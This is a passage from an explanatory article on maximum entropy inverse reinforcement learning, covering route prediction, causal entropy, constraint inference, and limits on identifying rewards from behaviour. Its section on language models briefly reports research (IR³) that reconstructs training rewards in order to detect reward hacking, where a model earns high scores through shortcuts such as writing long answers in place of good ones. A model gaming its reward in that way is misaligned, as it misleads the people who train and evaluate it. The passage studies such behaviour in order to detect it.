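To test the path model, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features counted the miles on each kind of road and the turns of each kind. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips. For the other 7,403 trips, they gave each model the start and the destination and compared its predicted route with the one the driver took:

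| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum margin model is fitted by searching for a reward that scores the demonstrated routes clearly above all others. The maximum entropy model matched only about one percentage point more of the drivers' route distance than the best alternative. Its advantage was larger in the probabilities it assigned. On a geometric average, it gave the drivers' routes nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did. However, every model in the comparison assumed that drivers try to keep some cost low, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model without a goal would predict worse.

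Later work was on a much larger scale than this experiment. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality worldwide. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the model had 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips. They know of no larger published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning.

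### When the world is random

A driver who turns left will reliably end up on the road to the left. In many other settings, the same action can have several outcomes, so the path depends on both the agent's actions and chance. In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying each path's weight by the probability of its random outcomes. They described this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

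A single choice is enough to show how it can fail. A safe action pays 1. A risky action pays 3 or −1 with equal chance, so it also pays 1 on average. If the reward equals the payoff, the path model gives the three possible paths these weights:

| Path | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action, payoff 1 | $e^{1}=2.72$ | 0.21 |
| Risky action, payoff 3 | $\tfrac12e^{3}=10.04$ | 0.78 |
| Risky action, payoff −1 | $\tfrac12e^{-1}=0.18$ | 0.01 |

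The model gives the risky action a probability of 0.79, although that action is no better on average. It also predicts that 98% of risky choices turn out well, when the true figure is 50%, in effect treating chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the error to how this model values an action with random outcomes. It uses the logarithm of the average of $e^{\text{payoff}}$ rather than the average payoff. For the risky action, this is 2.33. One very good outcome can dominate this figure, however bad the others are. If the bad outcome's payoff were −100 instead of −1, the risky action's average payoff would be −48.5, but the model would still give the action a probability of 0.79. Gleave and Toyer describe the model's agent as giving up some payoff in exchange for good luck. For an outcome with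 a probability of one half, it gives up ln 2, or 0.69, which reduces the payoff of 3 to 2.31.

They also show that the entropy of whole paths is the uncertainty in the agent's actions plus the uncertainty in how the world responds. Maximising this sum favours actions with unpredictable results even when there is no reward. This is why, with a uniform reference distribution, the robot at the door seemed to press its button two thirds of the time.

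The error also affects the rewards an observer infers. If an agent takes the safe action half the time, the path model can match this only with a reward weight of zero, which would suggest the agent is indifferent to payoffs. But an agent that cares a great deal about its average payoff could behave the same way.

### Causal entropy and the soft value recursion

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved this problem by leaving the world's randomness out of the entropy. *Causal entropy* is the uncertainty in each action given only what has happened before it. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, including everything relevant from the past, and $\pi(a_t\,|\,s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$, then

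$$H_{\text{causal}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t\,|\,s_t)\Bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what happens when the agent follows the policy $\pi$. The modeller must supply the *dynamics*, the probability $p(s'\,|\,s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the calculation doesn't adjust them. The aim is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose average feature totals match the demonstrated totals $\tilde F$. As before, Lagrange's method adds one multiplier for each feature:

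$$L(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\bigl(\theta\cdot f(s_t,a_t)-\ln\pi(a_t\,|\,s_t)\bigr)\Bigr]-\theta\cdot\tilde F$$

For fixed multipliers, one can find the best policy by starting at the last step and working backwards. Write $Q(s,a)$ for $\theta\cdot f(s,a)$. In each possible final state, the policy has to maximise

$$\sum_a\pi(a\,|\,s)\bigl[Q(s,a)-\ln\pi(a\,|\,s)\bigr]$$

This is an entropy plus an average, so the solution is again exponential. Each action has a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the maximum is $V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. At the step before, an action contributes its own features and then leads to some final state, each with a known $V$. Adding the average of these to $Q$ turns the earlier step into the same problem, and so on back to the start:

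$$Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\,|\,s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\,|\,s)=e^{\,Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

These equations are the *soft value recursion*. With $V$ set to the largest $Q$ instead of the logarithm of the sum, they would give the standard method for finding an optimal policy. The logarithm of the sum acts as a softened maximum. It gives 5.02 for two actions with $Q$ values of 5 and 1, and 1.69 for two actions with $Q$ values of 1 each.

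The safe and risky actions now both have a $Q$ of 1, so each has a probability of 0.5. If the bad outcome had a reward of −100, the probability of the risky action would be practically zero. When each action has only one possible result, the causal and path models agree, and $e^{V}$ is the total weight $R$ of all the ways to continue, which appeared in the derivation of Markov chains. When results are random, the causal model averages the logarithm of $R$, while the path model takes the logarithm of the average $R$.

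It remains to find the multipliers. With the best policy for the current $\theta$, the slope of $L$ is the predicted feature totals minus the demonstrated ones. A downhill step therefore changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\bigl(\tilde F-\mathbb{E}_\pi[F]\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $F$ is the list of feature totals along a path. The modeller runs the recursion backwards to get a policy, runs the policy forwards to predict the features, adjusts the weights, and repeats until the two sets of totals match.

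In the earlier example of the robot whose button opens a door, the latch works on half of all presses, the door opens in 40% of trials, and the only feature is whether it opens. With $\theta=0$, the robot presses half the time and the door opens in 25% of trials. Raising $\theta$ to 2.77 brings this up to 40%. The robot then presses in 80% of trials, compared with 60% under maximum caliber.

Gleave and Toyer prove that this procedure is equivalent to maximum likelihood when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Researchers can therefore replace the weighted sum with a neural network and still fit it to the demonstrated actions, though the result no longer follows from matching a few averages. The forecaster's guarantee also holds here. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, given the dynamics and the feature averages, the causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss when predicting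 actions one at a time.

The 2010 paper tested the method on simulated agents. In pursuit games with three agents on a small grid, it predicted moves consistently better than a model that treated luck incorrectly. It also predicted a mechanic's tests and repairs better than a model based on past frequencies, even when it was trained on a tenth as much data. From five imperfect demonstrations of hovering a simulated helicopter, it produced a controller that did at least as well as the demonstrations. These tests favoured the method, because the researchers generated the behaviour by adding randomness to policies that were optimal for some reward.

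### Where the randomness comes from

A policy of this form is *soft-optimal*: it takes better actions more often, but sometimes takes worse ones. Modellers often write it with a *rationality parameter* $\beta$:

$$\pi(a\,|\,s)\propto e^{\,\beta Q(s,a)},\qquad V(s)=\frac1\beta\ln\sum_a e^{\,\beta Q(s,a)}$$

At $\beta=0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten leaves the policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has strong desires or chooses carefully. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard way to combine data from demonstrators of different skill. The modeller assumes that they share one reward and fixes a separate $\beta$ for each demonstrator before fitting that reward.

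Gleave and Toyer interpret the randomness as mistakes. Some economists assume instead that a person always takes the best action, but that the observer can't see some of the payoffs. They reached the same equations in the field of dynamic discrete choice, which developed independently according to Rawat and Rust. If the hidden payoffs follow a particular lopsided bell-shaped distribution, called extreme value, the person's choices look soft-optimal. The entropy in the equations is then the average value of the hidden payoffs. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether an agent makes mistakes, likes variety or knows something that the observer doesn't.

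### What the goal adds

Compared with maximum entropy inference over paths, this method needs four more things:

- *A split between the agent and the world.* The modeller must decide which events are the agent's actions and which are the world's responses.
- *Known dynamics.* The modeller must know how the world responds to each action, including actions the agent seldom takes. An error here distorts the reward. If the observer of the door wrongly thought that the latch worked on 80% of presses, 40% openings would imply that the robot pressed half the time, and the reward for an open door would come out as zero.
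- *Planning ahead.* The probability of an action depends on features that may come many steps later, as though the agent knew the dynamics and had worked out the consequences.
- *A reward that persists.* The modeller expects the same weights to apply when the world changes.

The first three don't require the agent to want anything. Ziebart and colleagues wrote in 2010 that their method suits any sequence in which later information cannot influence earlier variables. They also advised reading the utilities in their diagrams as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions". Gleave and Toyer think the soft recursion's resemblance to the equations for optimal planning makes it only "(somewhat) justified" to call the multipliers reward weights.

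The fourth assumption produces new predictions. If an open door is worth 2.77 to the robot and an engineer improves the latch so that it works on 90% of presses, the robot should press in 92% of trials. Someone who had recorded only its policy would still predict 80%. A reward of 1.39 for the press itself would fit the original record equally well and would also predict 80%. The prediction therefore depends on how well an observer can identify the reward.

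Economists accept this risk because they want to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for researchers to estimate the effect of a cut from past changes, so they inferred drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would benefit most citizens, bring in more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions assume that the inferred preferences would stay the same after the reform.

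### Inferring forbidden states

An observer may know roughly what an agent is trying to do but not what it must avoid. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward fixed and infer forbidden states, actions or features. They call these constraints, although they are not measured averages. Forbidding something removes every path that includes it and divides the lost probability among the remaining paths. If the removed paths had a total probability $m$ and none of the $N$ demonstrations used them, the demonstrations become more probable by a factor of

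$$\left(\frac{1}{1-m}\right)^{N}$$

The best single prohibition to add is therefore the one that excludes the largest share of expected behaviour without excluding any demonstration. For example, if 30% of sensible routes would cross a certain square and ten walkers all avoid it, forbidding the square makes their routes 35 times as probable. If only 1% of routes would cross it, the factor is 1.1, so the walkers' avoidance is very weak evidence that the square is forbidden. The method adds prohibitions one at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit too little, because otherwise it would forbid everything the demonstrators happened not to do.

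Scobee and Sastry tested this on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers first learned a reward from people crossing the empty space, then inferred which one-foot squares had become forbidden. The method found the obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three others. In a simulated grid with known prohibitions, it didn't detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move anyway.

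The method assumes that outcomes are certain and that no demonstrator ever breaks a rule. It also can't distinguish a prohibition from a very strong dislike, because forbidding a state is the limit of making its reward ever more negative. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still builds on the 2008 path model to infer constraints.

### Several players

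When several agents affect one another, the best action for each depends on what the others do. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2018) therefore replaces reward with *regret*, the amount an agent could have gained by changing its own action while the others kept to theirs. If a driver who took the bridge would have saved four minutes by taking the tunnel, the regret for that switch is four minutes.

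The observer doesn't know how the players value time, fuel and other features. Waugh and colleagues accept only predictions whose greatest average regret is no larger than that of the observed behaviour, whatever the values are, and choose the one with the highest entropy. The probability of a joint outcome $a$ is then

$$P(a)\propto\exp\Bigl(-\sum_d r_d(a\,|\,\theta_d)\Bigr)$$

where $r_d(a\,|\,\theta_d)$ is the regret for not making a particular change $d$, and each change has its own list of multipliers $\theta_d$. Waugh and colleagues interpret these lists as utility functions. Outcomes that would leave players with large regrets become less probable.

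They first simulated seven drivers who each choose one of four routes home, which gives 16,384 joint outcomes. The method came close to its best performance after only 16 observations. Simple frequencies eventually did better, but only with 10,000 observations. The learned utilities also helped when the game changed. When they added a highway, the method's log loss was 3.09 bits, compared with 4.18 for logistic regression on the same features, 6.8 for a uniform guess and 2.7 for the true behaviour. The method also did better when they added a driver, a fuel shortage and roadworks.

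The results with real people were more mixed. In a laboratory game, four students at a time decided whether to enter a market that paid less as more of them entered. When the only feature was expected payoff, the regret model predicted their choices better than logistic regression at every sample size. With features that summarised previous rounds, logistic regression was better on small samples, but the regret model overtook it on larger ones. Much of the students' seemingly strategic behaviour could therefore be predicted from recent rounds.

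Waugh and colleagues also predicted when six hotel chains in Texas would open or close a hotel, using 2,205 quarterly observations. Compared with a model that used only the frequency of each outcome, logistic regression reduced the log loss by 2.6%, single-agent inverse reinforcement learning by 4.3% and the regret model by 6.3%. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, but the regret model was better at predicting which chain would.

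*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) models very large populations by treating each agent as responding to the distribution of all the others. It maximises causal entropy over the policies that match the observed long-run features.

### Recent uses, including language models

Researchers still apply the method to people whose aims they cannot ask about. For example, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits rewards to the behaviour of payment fraudsters by alternately updating a reward and the policy that follows from it.

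Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 concerns language models. Some of it uses expert answers to train a model when nobody can write a good reward by hand. Running the soft recursion over all possible texts is impossible, so these methods often train two programs against each other. One produces answers, and the other learns to distinguish them from the experts' answers and so supplies the reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains both programs to reason before they respond, and needs no program to check whether an answer is correct. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) infers a reward for the separate steps of an expert's written reasoning instead of only the final answer.

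Such rewards are usually neural networks that are hard to inspect. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model write candidate rewards as computer code, which a person can read, and improve them through an evolutionary search. They tested the method on simulated robots, grid puzzles and tasks on an Android phone.

Ordinary imitation also has an interpretation in terms of rewards. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that training a language model to predict the next piece of an expert's text is equivalent to one form of inverse reinforcement learning. The soft recursion shows how to find the reward. Adding a piece of text $a$ to the text $s$ has a certain result $s'$, so

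$$\ln\pi(a\,|\,s)=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for adding it. Over a whole answer, the $V$ terms cancel except at the two ends. The logarithm of the answer's probability is therefore its total reward minus a constant that depends on the prompt, as long as $V$ is zero at the end. Rewards recovered in this way provide a signal for further training. But the identity holds for any policy that gives every continuation some probability, so it is not evidence that the language model pursues a goal.

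Other researchers try to discover what training has rewarded. An early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), used the maximum margin approach. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum entropy form to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores through shortcuts, such as writing long answers instead of good ones. It takes the formula that Song and Zhu tested on agents and applies it to whole responses. The reference distribution is the language model before it was trained on human preferences.

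The normaliser $Z$ in that formula is now a sum over every possible response to a prompt, which is infeasible to compute. Beigi and colleagues avoid it by mixing one response from the trained model with several from the original and training a network to pick out the trained model's response. The probability that a response came from the trained model is proportional to its probability after training divided by its probability before, and $Z$ cancels because it is the same for every response to the prompt. The network's scores are the reward divided by $\beta$, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model.

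In tests by Beigi and colleagues, the reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. Language models trained on the reconstructed rewards performed about as well as the originals, with win rates within two percentage points of 50%. The researchers then split the reward network's internal activity into simpler features and compared these features in known examples of reward hacking and in ordinary responses. The features they flagged identified hacked responses with over 90% precision.

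These results depend on the models having been trained on an explicit reward with the penalty that the formula assumes, a condition that seldom holds for animals or people. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards could produce the same policy, and aim only to find one that explains how training changed the model's responses. The comparison also uses only responses that one of the two models produced, so it is weak evidence about how the reward would rank responses that both models almost never give.

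## One set of observations, three descriptions

A goal, a policy and a probability distribution can fit the same record of behaviour equally well. Suppose a long log shows the robot in the room with its charger 55.4% of the time, in the room one metre away 29.2% of the time and in the room two metres away 15.4% of the time. Maximum entropy inference gives these frequencies from an average distance of 0.6 metres, but it doesn't determine how the robot moves between rooms, and two very different robots could have produced the same frequencies.

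The *drifter* has no working motor. Its rooms lie in a line on a floor that slopes down towards the charger, and vibration shakes it about. At each step, it slips one room outward with probability 0.158 or one room inward with probability 0.300, if there is a room on that side, and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run, as many moves go outward as inward between any two neighbouring rooms:

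$$0.158\,p(0)=0.300\,p(1),\qquad 0.158\,p(1)=0.300\,p(2)$$

Each room is therefore 0.158/0.300, or 0.527, times as probable as the room before it. The three probabilities must add up to one, so they are 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154.

The *chooser* can go straight to any room and chooses again at each step. Its reward is minus one for each metre from the charger, and its rationality parameter is 0.640. Under a soft-optimal policy, the probability of choosing a room at distance $d$ is proportional to $e^{-0.640d}$. This is the maximum entropy formula with the same multiplier, so the three frequencies are also the same.

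An observer who recorded the order of the visits can tell these robots apart. The drifter stays in the same room on 73% of steps and never jumps between the charger and the far room. The chooser stays in the same room on 42% of steps and makes that jump on 17%. But if the log records only every twentieth step, the drifter's successive recorded positions are almost independent, and this difference disappears too.

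### Moving the charger

Now someone moves the charger to the far room and changes nothing else. The chooser's frequencies reverse, to 0.154, 0.292 and 0.554. The drifter's stay the same, because the floor still slopes towards the first room.

To predict the frequencies after the move from the bare distribution, someone must first decide which constraint persists. The frequencies reverse if the robot's average distance from the charger is still 0.6 metres, but they stay the same if its average distance from the first room is still 0.6 metres. Both constraints held before the move, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

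Other changes separate the descriptions in other ways. The last column here assumes that the average distance from the charger persists:

| Change | Drifter | Chooser | Maximum entropy, average kept at 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger moves to the far room | 0.554, 0.292, 0.154 | 0.154, 0.292, 0.554 | 0.154, 0.292, 0.554 |
| Charger moves to the middle room | 0.554, 0.292, 0.154 | 0.257, 0.487, 0.257 | 0.300, 0.400, 0.300 |
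| Someone levels the floor | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.554, 0.292, 0.154 | 0.554, 0.292, 0.154 |
| A fourth room opens, 3 m away | 0.512, 0.270, 0.142, 0.075 | 0.512, 0.270, 0.142, 0.075 | 0.596, 0.252, 0.106, 0.045 |

With the charger in the middle room, the chooser's multiplier stays at 0.640 and its average distance falls to 0.513 metres. An observer who instead holds the average fixed has to lower the multiplier. Reading the multiplier as a reward therefore adds the testable claim that it will stay the same under a change that alters the average. The fourth room would not distinguish the drifter from the chooser, since both respond to it identically if the slope continues.

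The predictions require different amounts of information. An observer using maximum entropy inference needs a list of rooms and one average. An observer who describes the robot as a drifter needs the probability of each move in each room, and must also know that the slope causes the moves to predict the effect of levelling the floor. An observer who describes it as a chooser needs to know which rooms are available, what the robot values and how consistently it picks the better option. For problems with longer plans, this observer also needs to know how the world responds to each action.

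The observer also supplied the words "from the charger". An agent that values being near the first room would show the same frequencies before the charger is moved, but wouldn't follow the charger afterwards. So if the frequencies stay the same after the move, the observer can rule out the goal of being near the charger, but not goals in general.

A reversal wouldn't prove that the robot has a goal, either. A robot with a simple reflex could detect the charger's radio signal and drive one room towards it with probability 0.300 or one room away with probability 0.158. It would follow the charger to the far room just as the chooser does. Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests a harder test for a thermostat: connect its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat increases its output, which makes the room even colder.

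The equivalent for the robot is to swap its motor wires. The reflex then drives it away from the charger, and it spends only 15.4% of its time there. A chooser that has learned about the swap would still spend 55.4% of its time there, but one that hasn't would fail in the same way as the reflex. A failure could therefore mean that the robot has no goal or that it has a false belief about its motor.

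### Copying the actions

An observer who wants to assume nothing about goals can record what the agent does in each situation and copy it. *Behavioural cloning* fits a policy directly to pairs of situations and actions. With three rooms, this just means counting. A clone of the drifter moves outward with probability 0.158 and inward with probability 0.300. A clone of the chooser picks the first room with probability 0.554 wherever it starts.

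In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) call a cloned policy descriptive because it captures behaviour as it is, whereas normative models specify the best behaviour for some utility. In their classification, cloning doesn't assume that behaviour has a purpose, and neither does *distribution matching*, which looks for a policy that visits each combination of state and action about as often as the demonstrator does. Inverse reinforcement learning does assume a purpose, but they remark that it mostly uses the inferred utility as a mathematical step towards copying the demonstrator. For that use, the inferred utility doesn't have to be the demonstrator's real one.

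Cloning assumes that the same situation will produce the same actions. When the charger moves, both clones carry on as before, which is correct for the drifter but wrong for the chooser. When the floor becomes level, the drifter's clone is wrong. When the fourth room opens, neither clone has any record of what to do there.

A more complete record can fix some of this. If the situation includes the charger's position, and the log covers days with the charger in each room, a clone of the chooser will predict the reversal without referring to value. The advantage of a goal is that we can use it to predict the reversal from a log in which the charger never moved.

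In an essay on the pitfalls of inferring rewards, Steinhardt and Evans note that people driving in the 1930s and a self-driving car in 2016 had similar tasks, but it would be hard to improve the car by copying the drivers' actions. Software would never perform most of the actions in videos and books. Cloning, like inverse reinforcement learning, also has the difficulty that someone must first work out from the video what the actions were. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, for example, the modeller has to decide whether that counts as an action that reflects the pilot's values.

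### Hidden payoffs instead of mistakes

The chooser goes to the far room on 15% of its visits, although the charger room has a higher reward. These visits could be mistakes, or the chooser could be responding to payoffs that the observer can't see, as economists assume in the *random-utility model*.

Suppose each room also has some dust to collect, in an amount that varies from visit to visit and that only the robot can detect. Let $v_i$ be the visible payoff of room $i$, here 0, −0.640 or −1.280, and let the hidden payoffs be independent of one another. Assume that each hidden payoff is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$, which is the extreme value distribution. Room $i$ wins if its total payoff beats every other room's. Averaging over the possible values $x$ of its own hidden payoff gives

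$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\Bigl(-e^{-x}\sum_j e^{\,v_j-v_i}\Bigr)\,dx=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{\,v_j-v_i}}=\frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

Substituting $t=e^{-x}$ turns the integral into that of a simple exponential. For the charger room the sum is 1.805, and the probability is again 0.554. The exponential form comes from the assumed distribution of the dust. Normally distributed payoffs would give a different formula.

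The two explanations fit the same log but lead to opposite advice. If the chooser's trips away from the charger are mistakes, locking it in the charger room would raise its average payoff by 0.384. If it makes those trips to collect dust, locking it in would lower its average payoff by ln 1.805, or 0.591. An observer able to measure the dust could tell which explanation is right.

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that the match extends to sequences of choices. In the 1980s, the economist John Rust developed a method for estimating payoffs when each action has a hidden shock of this kind. If the visible payoff is a weighted sum of features, his method and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning adjust the weights in exactly the same way.

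Both methods have to solve the whole planning problem again after each adjustment. Some economists avoid this by first estimating how often people take each action in each state, as in behavioural cloning, then using those estimates to approximate the value of future choices. This is faster, but its accuracy depends on how good the estimates are.

### Which rewards behaviour can identify

Even if the model of choice is exactly right and the observer knows the policy perfectly, several rewards fit it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which ones. They use a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number below one, so that a reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much. For soft-optimal policies, two rewards produce the same behaviour only if one can turn into the other through some combination of two changes:

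- *Redistribution* raises the reward for some results of an action and lowers it for others, and keeps the action's average reward the same.
- *Potential shaping* adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving.

Neither change affects which of two policies is better in the environment where the observer watched the agent, so the inferred reward ranks all policies there as the true reward does. If the observer instead assumes the agent is perfectly optimal, they can tell from the agent's policy which policies are best, but usually not how the others rank.

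These guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. In the earlier door example, where the latch works half the time, a reward of 2.77 for an open door makes the robot press its button in 80% of trials. Redistribution also allows a reward of −100 when a press opens the door and +102.77 when it fails. The average for a press is still 1.39, so the predicted behaviour is still 80%. If an engineer then improves the latch so that it works 51% of the time, the average falls to −0.64, and this reward predicts that the robot will press in 35% of trials, while the simpler reward predicts just over 80%.

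Potential shaping causes a similar problem when the discount factor changes. With $\gamma=0.9$, a bonus of 90 for entering a room cancels a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. With $\gamma=0.95$, the discounted penalty is 95, so passing through the room appears to reduce the return by 5.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies identically, to 1, when they are opposites. They prove that after any change in the dynamics or the discount factor, however small, rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be at a distance of 1. (For the discount factor, the agent's actions must make some difference to what happens next.)

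This is a worst case. An observer could exclude the strange reward by requiring that the reward depend only on whether the door is open. The observer has to assume this sensible requirement, because nothing in the log of presses and openings supports it.

### When the observer doesn't know how the agent chooses

The problem gets worse when the observer also has to infer how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this mapping the *planner*, which includes all the agent's skills and biases. The observer sees only the policy that the planner and the reward produce together.

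Their first theorem has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. So we can't infer anything about the reward from behaviour without some assumption about the planner. They use an earlier result to show that an assistant trying to maximise someone's reward can therefore do badly whatever it does. Under some possible reward, its loss is at least half the largest possible, where loss is measured against the best it could have done.

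Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three pairs are almost as short as the policy itself:

- a planner that always outputs this policy, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of one for whatever the policy does
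- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of minus one for whatever the policy does

No pair can be much shorter than the policy, since anyone can compute the policy from the pair. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases contains more information than the policy, so it is longer. This argument is only partly formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design one that makes the realistic account short.

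The drifter illustrates the second pair. If the reward for each move is the logarithm of the drifter's probability of making it, the drifter is soft-optimal with a rationality parameter of one. The charger doesn't appear in this reward, and we can't use the reward to predict anything we couldn't already predict from the list of moves.

Every realistic account also has a counterpart with both the reward and the planner reversed. The chooser values being near its charger and usually picks the better room, while its counterpart values being far from the charger and usually picks the room that is worse by that measure. The two pick the same rooms with the same frequencies wherever the charger is, because the counterpart also follows it around the building. Watching the agent in more environments therefore can't show which account is right.

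An observer can predict the robot without ruling out the twin, but to help the robot, the observer must know whether to bring the charger closer or take it away. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable planner or reward, and that no observation can supply these. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions.

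If the goal is known, choices can reveal what an agent believes. Suppose an open door is worth 1 to an optimal robot, and someone offers it a payment for leaving the button alone. The robot will stop pressing when the payment exceeds its estimate of how often the latch works, so gradually raising the payment reveals the estimate. Lionel Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalizes this use of switching points. If an agent knows which of a large set of changes is in force and chooses nearly optimally under each one, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent stores this model internally. It also requires the utility as an input, and without it the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and model.

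### The cost of a slightly wrong model

In practice, a modeller knows only roughly how people choose, but some of the resulting errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate show that assuming the wrong rationality parameter still gives the right ranking of policies, because the error only changes the scale of the reward. One version of the soft-optimal model applies the exponential formula to the values of acting optimally afterwards. It still identifies the best policies when the agent's probabilities aren't exponential, as long as the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no errors of this kind.

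None of the standard models is robust to errors in the dynamics or the discount factor. Even a tiny error can produce a distance of about 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated. This is a serious problem because modellers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the sign of the inferred reward. If the robot presses its button in 50.1% of trials, the inferred reward for pressing is 0.004, and at 49.9% it is −0.004. No one could distinguish these two policies using a realistic log. Skalse and Abate note that their proof relies on agents that are nearly indifferent, like this one, and that such agents may be rare.

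Steinhardt and Evans give more everyday examples. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed. If we model people as knowing everything relevant, we will infer that this person wanted a walk and not a drink.

They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise. After she had put the task off for six days, this model assigned a very high probability to finishing it being worth less to her than the effort. When she did finish, the model attributed her whole record to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. Another model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which immediate costs weigh so heavily that people keep postponing things they care about. This model never assigned a high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort.

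Better prediction won't always correct such mistakes. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work is right on 99% of days. A model with the correct goal could be right every day, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would make it predict worse than the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of how someone works would reveal the purpose. They answer with an example from language modelling, where models that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted it better than models based on its grammatical structure.

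### Constraints rewritten as beliefs

Researchers working on the *free energy principle* describe the same kind of system in terms of beliefs. They treat anything that persists, such as a cell or an animal, as if it were predicting its surroundings and avoiding surprises. An event's *surprise* is minus the logarithm of its probability. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) claim that a system that minimises its free energy can equally well be understood as maximising its entropy under a constraint. They use "belief" to mean only a probability distribution, not a conviction that could be true or false.

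The three rooms are enough to test the algebra. Let $q$ be any distribution over the rooms, $\bar d$ its average distance from the charger and $p$ the maximum entropy distribution. Define the free energy as the multiplier times the average distance, minus the entropy:

$$F(q)=0.640\,\bar d-H(q)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-\ln Z$$

The sum on the right is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise, so $p$ has the lowest free energy, 0.384 − 0.975 = −0.591, compared with −0.459 for the uniform distribution. Minimising $F$ therefore gives the same answer as maximising the entropy, and the first part of the claim is correct. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) describes constrained entropy maximisation as mathematically dual to active inference, the theory's account of perception and action. It makes this claim for systems whose motion combines a regular drift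 with random noise (Langevin dynamics).

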